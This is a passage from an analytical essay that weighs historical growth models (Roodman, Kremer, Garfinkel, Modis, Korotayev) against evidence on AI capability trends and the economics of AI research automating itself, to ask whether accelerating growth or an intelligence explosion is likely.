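*1960* (Alexander 2019) treats the slowdown in population growth as the event that cancelled the singularity. The American record fits this explanation poorly. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, yet, as Roodman notes, income per person kept growing at about 1.7 per cent a year. The United States is not a fair test of a worldwide feedback loop between population and progress, because a country can use ideas from elsewhere. But if the link were close and fast-acting, one would expect to see more of it there.

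### Roodman's curve with random shocks

Smooth curves treat plagues and wars as errors around a path that history then resumes. In a feedback loop the damage lasts, because a plague leaves fewer people to have ideas in the next century. David Roodman, who was working at Open Philanthropy, built a model in which shocks carry forward in this way. In simplified form,

growth rate of output = sy^B + δ + a random shock,

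where y is gross world product and δ covers steady gains and losses that don't depend on its size. A B of 0 gives exponential growth and a B of 1 the simplest hyperbola. Any B above 0 leads to infinity in finite time if nothing interferes. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Apart from shocks and the δ term, each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46 per cent, and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long.

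His main series starts in 10,000 BC with four million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year, for a total of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. He left out the previous million years partly because the figures are so speculative, and partly because ideas may have spread differently before language.

Roodman simulated alternative histories from the same starting point. In one of the twenty he shows in his essay for Coefficient Giving, output explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't exploded by AD 5000. The median explosion date is 1527. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. He had hoped that randomness would make the explosion possible rather than almost certain. These odds account for randomness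 and imprecise estimates, but they assume that the model has the right form.

Roodman tested his growth model by refitting it to the data up to each date and checking where the next observation fell among the model's simulated outcomes. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Under a correct model, any given three consecutive observations would all be above the 90th percentile only one time in a thousand. All four observations since 1990 were low.

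On a smooth curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, output would have been growing at about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. The world economy had doubled over the previous 19 years, a rate of only 3.7 per cent. The slowdown has little effect on the model's forecast, which depends on the level of output and not on how fast output has recently grown. A larger economy therefore means higher forecast growth, even after decades of disappointing growth. This makes 2047 a poor forecast, but the misses are still informative. The nineteenth-century miss suggests that industry was more of a break than a single curve allows, and the recent one is what we would expect to see if the feedback between population and output had broken.

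Roodman's better argument is theoretical. Standard growth models produce steady growth because their builders assume technology and labour grow at fixed rates. Roodman instead lets the economy reinvest in everything, including people and ideas. Suppose it starts with one unit of every input and produces one unit of output. If a generation of investment doubles all the inputs, technology included, output quadruples, because there are twice as many resources and people use them twice as well. The next generation can then invest four times as much, which triples the inputs to six units each and raises output ninefold, to 36.

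Growth in such an economy is essentially never steady. It either takes off or decays, and a tiny difference at the start can determine which. In one pair of simulations, Roodman got an explosion around 1800 when he set the initial stock of every input except people at 0.03117, but at 0.03107 the economy never escaped poverty. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He interprets these results as a sign of instability in both directions.

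The instability survives even if ideas get much harder to find. With Roodman's illustrative numbers, it would disappear only if each doubling of technology cut the yield of research spending by a factor of more than 512. In American data since 1930, the factor appears to be about 8. But this result assumes that higher output leads to more people. If labour grows at a fixed rate instead and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold in his equations falls to about 3. Because 8 is well above that, the economy settles into steady growth, so the same theory can explain both the old acceleration and why it stopped.

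### How much the old figures can show

The various fits share most of their early data, so they are not independent confirmations. Kremer took population figures since 10,000 BC from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and earlier figures from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. DeLong's *Estimating World GDP* (1998) took population from Kremer, and Hanson (2000) built on DeLong's series. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also uses DeLong's data, and reports that growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy.

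The main alternative is the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. His estimates for the period before 1500 also draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones's atlas, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), which found no other long-run series of world output that came close to best practice. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that some of their early estimates had little evidence behind them, writing that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky", or at least "not often".

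Kremer answers the charge of bad data by arguing that random errors should hide the pattern, because an underestimate at one date makes the growth that follows look too fast for so small a population. He adds that the atlas's estimates seem to reflect a belief that population jumped after great inventions and then levelled off, so they should not have produced a hyperbola by design. Both points are fair, but neither helps if one important figure is badly wrong.

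The population in AD 1 is such a figure. McEvedy and Jones put it at 170 million, while the demographer John Durand gave a range with a midpoint of 300 million. The table keeps Kremer's figures of 4 million for 10,000 BC and 545 million for 1600 and changes only the AD 1 figure.

| World population in AD 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Yearly growth, AD 1 to 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (McEvedy and Jones) | 0.037% | 0.073% |
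| 255 million (half as many again) | 0.042% | 0.047% |
| 300 million (Durand's midpoint) | 0.043% | 0.037% |

Growth roughly doubles after AD 1 with the first figure but slows with the last. Even in Kremer's own series, the rise is far from smooth. Population doubled between 1000 and 500 BC, but grew by only 56 per cent in the first thousand years AD.

### A hyperbola or a single step

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Ben Garfinkel examined these series and several archaeological ones that economists had apparently not used before, and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The best-founded series were, if anything, weak evidence against a hyperbola. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks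 a one-off transition explains the rise at least as well as a hyperbolic trend does. He also suspects that Kremer's model overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times.

Garfinkel tested the strict claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which means B equals 1. Roodman's estimate of B is only 0.55, yet his curve still reaches infinity in finite time. Evidence against a B of exactly 1 is therefore compatible with much of the single-curve reading. The objection to the data is more serious because it applies to any value of B.

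Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who wrote *Hyperbolic growth*, largely accepted that complaint in his reply. He agreed that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 would spoil the comparison, and that the real error could easily be larger. But he didn't think this favoured a step, because slow growth in the Middle Ages had also been one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration. Throwing out the period therefore removes evidence on both sides and leaves people closer to what they believed beforehand.

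Before considering the data, Christiano finds continuous acceleration more likely than separate phases. He compares Roodman's model with a model of three exponentials, one for each phase, which has more parameters and so must fit better to be preferred. He thinks it fits terribly after 1500, where the data are best, because growth kept speeding up instead of switching once to a faster rate. He adds that people take separate phases seriously mainly because of a traditional belief in two revolutions, which rests on the same sort of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects.

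He finds the archaeological series equally unconvincing. Two exponentials can describe each series, but the change from one to the other comes at a different point in each. Pairs of exponentials also looked fine when he fitted them to simulated data from continuous, noisy growth. He also distrusts population estimates from radiocarbon dates, because people leave different things behind when they change how they live. Of the old series, he would expect only China's to be informative by itself, and he thinks Roodman's model would fit it better than exponentials do once both allow for noise.

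Another contributor gave little weight to counting adjustable numbers and preferred evidence from similar systems. In his experience, industries and organisations tend to improve in bursts and then level off. Christiano answered that productivity in semiconductors, farming and manufacturing has risen fairly steadily for decades.

Christiano's point about the years after 1500 counts strongly against an abrupt switch. It counts less against the transition Garfinkel describes, which takes centuries, or the gradual blending of farming and industry in Hanson's preferred model, though that blending adds yet another adjustable number. Christiano also concedes that the recent slowdown fits continuous acceleration badly. A commenter under *Hyperbolic growth* gives the slowdown more weight, noting that world output has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate has fallen from about 6 per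 cent to about 3.5. Growth had always sped up over three doublings before, so the commenter suspects that peak growth is in the past.

*A note on historical economic growth* calls the old data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which is perhaps generous for the period before 1500. From then until the 1960s, the acceleration is hard to dispute. The surviving figures probably can't show whether it continued a much older trend.

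### What could restart the acceleration

If growth comes in separate phases, a faster one requires a new way of growing that nobody can identify in advance. On the single-curve reading, growth stopped accelerating when more output stopped leading to more people, so anything that output can buy and that does a person's work would restore the feedback. Alexander suggests that AI could do this by turning money into researchers. In Roodman's equations, such a substitute would make labour depend on output again, and the threshold would return from 3 to 512. The American estimate of 8 would then be on the unstable side again.

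Acceleration could restart gradually. If it began from a doubling time of 20 years with Roodman's B of 0.55, the following doublings would take about 14, 9 and 6 years, and output would be doubling every year after roughly six decades. With a B of 1, it would reach that pace in just under four decades. Even the faster schedule is gradual compared with Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles in weeks. But these exponents come from a history in which every new researcher had to grow up first, so they may understate how fast a restored feedback loop could run with machines as researchers.

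Garfinkel sees no ancient trend of accelerating growth to resume, and so less reason to expect an explosion. His reading removes one argument for a restart, but growth could still accelerate if machines can replace people in producing ideas, even if every population figure before 1500 is worthless. Without that replacement, the acceleration would not return even if growth over the last ten thousand years fit a hyperbola perfectly.

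## Whether present technology is on an S-curve near its top

The slower growth since the 1960s could also mean that technology as a whole follows an S-curve and has passed its midpoint. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has defended this view since 2002, when he predicted that the rate of change in people's lives would soon peak.

### Modis's milestones

Modis measures progress by the gaps between great events. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, lists 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. He takes a milestone's importance to be the complexity it adds multiplied by the years until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity that milestone i adds is

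ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ,

where I is the shared importance and ΔTᵢ the gap before the next milestone. The table applies this to his last six, with I set at 1.

| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1513 | 287 | 0.003 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1800 | 103 | 0.010 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 | 0.022 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 0.022 |
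| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | unknown | unknown |

The growth rate of a logistic curve is shaped like a bell, and Modis fits such a bell to the first 13 values, plotted by milestone number rather than date. The bell peaks at number 13.71, between the internet and AI. The fit implies that the next milestone would come 27 years after AI, around 2050, and the one after that about 35 years later. Modis expects the 2050 milestone to combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and to add less complexity than AI.

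None of the values he fits is on the falling side of the bell curve. He infers the peak because the gaps have been shrinking more slowly, and this inference depends heavily on two equal gaps of 46 years between clusters of inventions that each took decades. AI can't be assigned a value until the next milestone arrives. If that happened in 2033, its value would be 0.1, more than two and a half times the height of the fitted peak.

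The forecasting record is hard to judge for a similar reason, since Modis makes the forecasts and also decides whether a milestone has occurred. His *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* revisits his 2002 predictions, which were based on a list of milestones from the history of the universe. An exponential trend would have brought new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. His logistic curve put the next one at around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In the 2026 paper, AI is a milestone by itself and arrives in 2023. This isn't quite a failed forecast, because the two lists of milestones differ.

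Modis offers two reasons for a slowdown. The first is that societies rein in runaway trends, as he says they did with deadly car accidents. The second is that population growth is slowing. On his logistic fit, the number of people added each year peaked in 1997, and he says complexity follows population growth with a lag of 23 to 25 years, about the time a newborn takes to grow up. But in Kremer's model, a growing population produces more ideas than before even if it adds fewer people each year.

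### Korotayev's turning point

*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that one can read Modis's 2002 milestones either as the first half of a logistic curve or as a sequence that ends in a singularity. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the second curve and drew a conclusion close to Modis's. He took the rate of progress y to be one divided by the gap between milestones, and found

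y = 2.054 / (2029 − t),

a hyperbola that explains 99.9 per cent of the variation. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov gave 2027, almost the same date as the doomsday formula of von Foerster and colleagues.

Korotayev thinks the mathematical singularity at that date marks a turning point, after which progress will slow for a long time rather than explode. Population growth began to slow decades before the date at which the doomsday formula reaches infinity, and he thinks technological progress has begun to slow too.

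The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. In the formula, each gap is about half the time remaining until 2029. Any list in which events thin out steadily with age will roughly fit this pattern, and people record the recent past in more detail. A hyperbola fitted to a list compiled around 2000 will therefore give a date soon afterwards. That could explain why two independent lists agree, even if the underlying rate of change never followed a hyperbola.

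The predicted date also depends on the method. In IQ.HSE's *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania*, an interview from the coronavirus pandemic, Korotayev says that a singularity already occurred in 2018. He expects another acceleration from about 2030 and a turning point in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. That forecast is based on four historical eras, lasting 30,000, 9,400, 525 and about 150 years, each assumed to contain six phases in the same proportions. The last era began in 1955, so its length is also a forecast. Grinin and his co-authors likewise expect a powerful acceleration after the 2030s, followed by a slowdown and a singularity in the early 22nd century.

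Korotayev gives other evidence for a slowdown, including a fall in the number of truly important patents since the 1950s and 1960s. Although he is the main advocate of the turning point, he allows for a new wave of growth soon. He thinks the 2030s will be more productive than the 2010s but less productive than the mid-20th century.

### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies reach their limits, but in a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2005), he argued that new paradigms always arise to keep up the pace of progress. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and he expected three-dimensional molecular computing and nanotubes to replace transistors. He argued on the website Edge that this happens because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, and now use computers to design computers.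 He calls this the Law of Accelerating Returns.

In another piece for Edge, he estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the 21st century will bring 20,000 years of progress at its starting rate. Counting each decade at its final rate gives about that figure, 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

A chain of S-curves can produce steady, accelerating or slowing growth. Suppose each technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, and the midpoints are 20 years apart. The total then grows by about 12 per cent a year over the long run, even though each technology levels off. If the midpoints are 40 years apart, growth falls to about 6 per cent. If the midpoints are 20 years apart but each ceiling is only twice as high as the last, growth is about 3.5 per cent. For growth to accelerate, the gaps between midpoints must keep shrinking or the ratio of each ceiling to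 the last must keep rising.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) prove a related result in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* for technologies that multiply one another's effects. If capability is the product of several logistic curves, one for each technology, its percentage growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of curves that have not yet reached their midpoints. This rate therefore falls each time a curve passes its midpoint, unless a new curve joins.

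Growth continues from one S-curve to the next only if a better technology is physically possible, someone finds it before the old one is exhausted, and someone pays to develop it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives an example in which the last condition wasn't met. The air speed record rose through three or four generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop anything faster. Better tools may make a successor technology easier to find, but they don't guarantee one.

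### Three waves of AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, apply the idea of successive S-curves to AI itself. Their formula is a sum of logistic curves,

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)),

where aᵢ is the ceiling of wave i, mᵢ its midpoint and wᵢ a measure of how slowly it unfolds. They fit this to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023.

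| Wave | Ceiling (systems) | Midpoint | w (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957.3 | 2.3 |
| Second | 63 | 1993.3 | 7.3 |
| Third | 1,665 | 2024.5 | 4.3 |

The third wave, the era of deep learning, grows fastest in mid-2024. Jin and colleagues expect it to fade between 2035 and 2040, as the curve rises from 92 to 97 per cent of its ceiling. The total activity predicted for 2040 is still about twice that of 2023.

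They fitted the same kind of curve to the cumulative number of AI papers on a preprint server from 2008 to 2023, and got a midpoint of 2024.9 and an end around 2036. They also found that the number of internet users and the number of transistors in new graphics chips would approach saturation after 2035, which they take as a warning about future supplies of data and computing power. They conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future without a fundamental breakthrough.

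The 2024 peak is an extrapolation, because the data stop before it. By the end of 2023 the third wave had not reached half its fitted height, and a ceiling is hardest to estimate at that stage. Separate fits for academia, industry and collaborations between them show how uncertain the result is. Their third waves grow fastest in 2017.6, 2022.8 and 2021.7 respectively. All three are slowing after 2022.8, so their sum must be too, but the fit to the total grows fastest in 2024.5. The three ceilings add up to 1,192 systems, while the fit to the total gives 1,665. Systems from outside the three groups may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

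Jin and colleagues say that their comparison with other curves strongly refutes continued exponential growth. The comparison does count against a single exponential running from 1950 to 2023, but they didn't test a model in which earlier waves flatten and the current one stays exponential. Another formula, the log-periodic power law, did almost as well as theirs on a score that penalises extra parameters (168.9 against 168.6, where lower is better), though its average percentage error was larger, at 15 per cent against 3. Runchey explains in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* that this formula contains a critical date at which the pattern of growth has to change. For some parameter values, it describes faster-than-exponential growth towards a singularity, which is nearly the opposite of what Jin and colleagues' formula implies.

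Even if the third wave fades on schedule, a singularity could still come soon, because the formula cannot date a fourth wave that has not begun. Jin and colleagues find that each wave started before the previous one ended, and they expect new breakthroughs before the third is over. In their fit, the second wave was four times as large as the first, and the third was 26 times as large as the second. This pattern looks more like Kurzweil's chain of S-curves than the approach to a final ceiling.

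### Whether counts measure capability

A count of well-known systems gives minor and major advances the same weight. It also depends on who compiles the list and how many companies can afford to build a leading system. If training became so expensive that only three companies could do it, the count would level off even if each new system were far better than the last.

Counts of papers measure capability even less directly. They depend on how many people work in a field, how they divide their results into articles and how much their employers let them publish. In the curve fitted to computational linguistics papers, growth is fastest in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. That may describe publications up to 2023 fairly well, but it is an implausible date for the fastest progress in language models.

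The good fits are also less informative than they seem, because cumulative totals can never fall. A bad year only makes the line a little flatter, so almost any smooth rising curve will fit it closely. The counts are reasonable evidence that AI research comes in waves, but weak evidence about how capable the systems are.

### Capability since 2024

Two series measure capability more directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many standard tests into one score by jointly estimating how difficult each test is and how capable each system is. The 50 per cent time horizon, from the non-profit METR, is the length of task that an AI system completes in 50 per cent of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

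According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its page on GPT-6 Astra, the best score on the index rose 16.5 points in 21 months, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024. It then rose 24.7 points in the next 21 months, to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If AI progress had been fastest in mid-2024, the index should have slowed since then.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested more carefully whether progress had sped up. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. Progress had sped up on the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (systems trained to work through a problem before they answer) and one for other models, with the reasoning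 models' scores rising two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, in which systems get five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

None of the eight curves was an S-curve, so the study is evidence of a past acceleration but doesn't test whether a ceiling is near. The three measures that sped up also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train systems on them. Progress elsewhere may have been slower. The index's units are also arbitrary. Equal steps on it need not be equal steps in usefulness, so a straight line on it doesn't show that anything in the world is growing at a constant rate.

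METR measures its horizons in a natural unit, time, and they have grown very fast. One of the researchers who worked on them, writing for METR (2026), estimated that they grew about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026, or doubled every three and a half months. The same researcher warns that people overstate the precision of the figures and often misread them. For example, a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system can work alone for two hours.

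Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 software tasks. For 29 per cent of them, METR had no valid timings of people doing the task, so the length is an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. Correcting for this makes a recent slowdown less likely, since the leading systems passed the easy stretch some time ago. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

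The last system on the reproduced plot is Claude Mythos, from May 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that an early version of it has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. METR's plot would therefore not show whether horizons have started to flatten since then.

### An S-curve fitted to time horizons

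Ge and colleagues argue that METR's figures fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 record-setting systems from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. Its squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is less decisive than it seems. They fitted their curve by minimising errors in the horizon itself, so the few longest horizons largely determine it, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Judging both curves by errors in the horizon therefore favours Ge and colleagues' curve. It also has more adjustable parameters, and they tested it only on the data they had used to fit it.

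They also fitted a model with a separate logistic curve for reasoning, which multiplies the abilities of the underlying language model. The curve for the underlying abilities reaches its midpoint in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning reaches its midpoint in June 2026. In this account, gains from reasoning hid the flattening of the earlier technology, and progress will level off unless another breakthrough follows. The model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so METR's published plot ends too early to show which is more accurate. Epoch AI's index extends beyond July and shows no levelling off by September.

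Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and say that continued exponential growth is also plausible. A version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the next system released after Ge and colleagues' analysis was already far off their curve. A small example shows how easily this can happen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, 214 minutes for GPT-5, released on 7 August, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November. The only logistic curve through these three points has a ceiling of 400 minutes (6.7 hours) and a midpoint in late July 2025, within two months of the midpoint Ge and colleagues found.

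In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of about 12 hours, nearly twice that ceiling of under 7 hours. The best logistic fit to all four points on a logarithmic scale is now an exponential, with no finite ceiling. Without Opus 4.5, the fit gives a ceiling of 38 hours. The estimate therefore changes greatly when a single system is added or removed. METR has also revised some of the earlier values by up to a fifth, and the 12-hour figure is rough, which makes any such ceiling even less certain.

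Astral Codex Ten adds other curves that forecasters wrongly expected to flatten soon. The United Nations repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters expected the same of new solar power, but both trends continued. These examples were chosen because the forecasts failed, and the air speed record did flatten. The post's better advice, which *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* also gives, is to study the process behind a curve. For example, knowing how many people a disease can infect gives a forecaster a reason to expect a particular ceiling, which fitting a curve to past horizons does not.

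Astral Codex Ten suggests that someone who knows nothing about the process behind a trend should assume it will last about as long again as it already has. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, this rule gives it an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22 per cent chance of ending within two. But the result depends on the starting date. If the trend began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, it is only about two years old and has an even chance of ending within the next two.

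## How AI that improves AI would speed up and level off

When AI systems help build their successors, the speed of progress depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, how long each round takes, and how much room for improvement is left.

Researchers call AI that improves AI "recursive self-improvement", but they define it differently. METR (2026) notes that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI systems to their own improvement, while others reserve it for AI research done without people or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Some feedback already exists, because programmers at AI companies write code with AI systems. Researchers don't yet know whether it can make progress accelerate without a constantly growing supply of people and chips.

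### How AI labour changes the research equation

Most recent models start from the equation by Charles Jones that Kremer borrowed for population and technology. Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β).

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, the amount of useful work it does with a given amount of computing power. L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each one.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 62 per cent. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate of A falls by 29 per cent each time A doubles.

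Now suppose AI systems do all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = HA, where H is the amount of computing power. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δH^λA^(1+λ−β).

Each doubling of A now multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates even if the number of chips stays fixed. With the values above, each doubling of software raises the growth rate by 15 per cent, whereas with human researchers each doubling lowered it by 29 per cent.

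Ord points out that this is an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence, since the AI researchers become cheaper to run but no smarter. He treats the equation as something of a lower bound, because they could also work on making their successors smarter.

Authors use r for two different summaries of λ and β. Ord's r is the exponent 1 + λ − β. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use r for the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles, which equals λ/β if research grows steadily. Both versions are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but their values usually differ. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.2, Ord's r is 1.5 and Forethought's is 3.5. From here on, r means Forethought's ratio.

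### Fizzle or explosion

Forethought illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. Suppose ideas then get harder to find, so that the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. The number of researchers doubles each time, but the number of papers needed triples, so each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows.

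If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes one and a half months and the third a little over one. The infinite series of doublings is complete after eight months. Ideas still get harder to find in this case, but the research force grows faster than the difficulty.

The table shows how sensitive the outcome is to r if the first doubling takes one month.

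| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 3 times | 50% longer | 16-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 35% longer | 32-fold |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 4,096-fold |
| 1.7 | 1.5 times | 25% shorter | infinite after 4 months |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 37% shorter | infinite after 2.7 months |

A fizzle can still be fast. Forethought compares the 30-fold gain at an r of 0.7 with the yearly improvement of leading AI systems around the time of writing. That improvement also drew on more and better chips, whereas the gain in the fizzle would come from software alone, in systems that could already do all AI research.

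The month-long first doubling assumes that research speeds up suddenly when AI takes it over. Forethought estimates that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guesses that full automation could shorten this to a month or two. This is because training a leading system takes much more computing power than running it, so a company with enough chips to train one could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and probably millions within a few years.

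The jump could also be much smaller. If the first capable systems had to compute for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would then have to reduce the computing time before progress sped up much. The size of this initial jump doesn't depend on r, so a large jump could be followed by a slowdown if r is below 1, and a small jump could be followed by acceleration if r is above 1.

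### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate r before research is automated, because in the model the same ratio applies to human research. They need to know how fast software improved and how fast the research behind it grew. Forethought collected estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
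| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from fewer trials (reinforcement learning) | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The figure for algorithms in general is the roughest. The typical algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient a year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. Forethought simply divides the first rate by the second. Even the image recognition estimate, which Forethought considers more relevant to AI than Epoch AI's other four, ranges from 0.8 to 2.4.

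These estimates mostly leave out gains from adapting a system after its main training, and they leave out new abilities entirely. Each omission might justify doubling r, so Forethought raises its best guess to 1 to 4. But the stock of hardware grew quickly throughout the period, and researchers may owe much of their success to ever larger experiments. Forethought therefore lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 for a scenario in which the stock of chips is fixed.

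The threshold of 1 is proportionally in the middle of that range, since 0.5 is half of it and 2 is double. Forethought still calls an explosion from software alone "at least decently likely" if people don't prevent it. The numbers seem to support closer to an even chance, and they depend heavily on adjustments for which there is little data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct method. The ratio of λ to β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, provided both rates are steady. Effort here includes computing power for experiments as well as people. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so effort has perhaps tripled each year.

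The estimates of efficiency growth that they collect vary much more. Two estimates for the first and longest stage of training are 2.5-fold and threefold a year, while two for the whole process are 3.5-fold and tenfold. If effort triples each year, these imply ratios of 0.8, 1, 1.1 and 2.1. Whether the result is a fizzle or an explosion therefore depends on the measure of progress used.

A ratio above 1 is also not enough by itself, because AI labour is only one part of research effort. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four AI companies to estimate whether more labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback through research in other fields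 and through investment, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

A forum post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argues that all claims about such an explosion rest on weak data and misspecified models. It calls the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain and recommends targeted experiments, such as holding computing power fixed and measuring how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is hard to measure this from historical data because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together.

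### Acceleration without a mathematical singularity

In the research equation, growth that accelerates always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of a power of A. If progress follows some other rule dA/dt = f(A), the time it takes to get from the starting level to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

Each small gain in A takes a time equal to its size divided by f(A), and the integral adds up these times. If f(A) rises fast enough, the sum is finite and the curve has a mathematical singularity, meaning that A becomes infinite in a finite time. If f(A) rises more slowly, the sum is infinite and A never becomes infinite, although its growth may still accelerate forever.

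The rule dA/dt = kA log A is an example of the second kind. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A squares itself at regular intervals. If A starts at 2 and squares itself every year, it reaches 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and, after five years, about 4.3 billion. The percentage growth rate doubles every year, yet A remains finite at every date. Ord finds this rule plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn from one another. For a continuous process, however, he considers it a narrow possibility that slightly stronger diminishing returns would rule out.

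In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) shows that the outcome depends heavily on how the engineer's intelligence affects the rate of progress. In his basic model, AI's intelligence doubles every 18 months until it matches that of its human engineers, and then AI replaces them. If AI starts at a hundredth of the human level, it catches up after ten years, and its intelligence becomes infinite a little over two years later. When he makes progress depend on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, AI's intelligence no longer becomes infinite in a finite time.

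### Generation time

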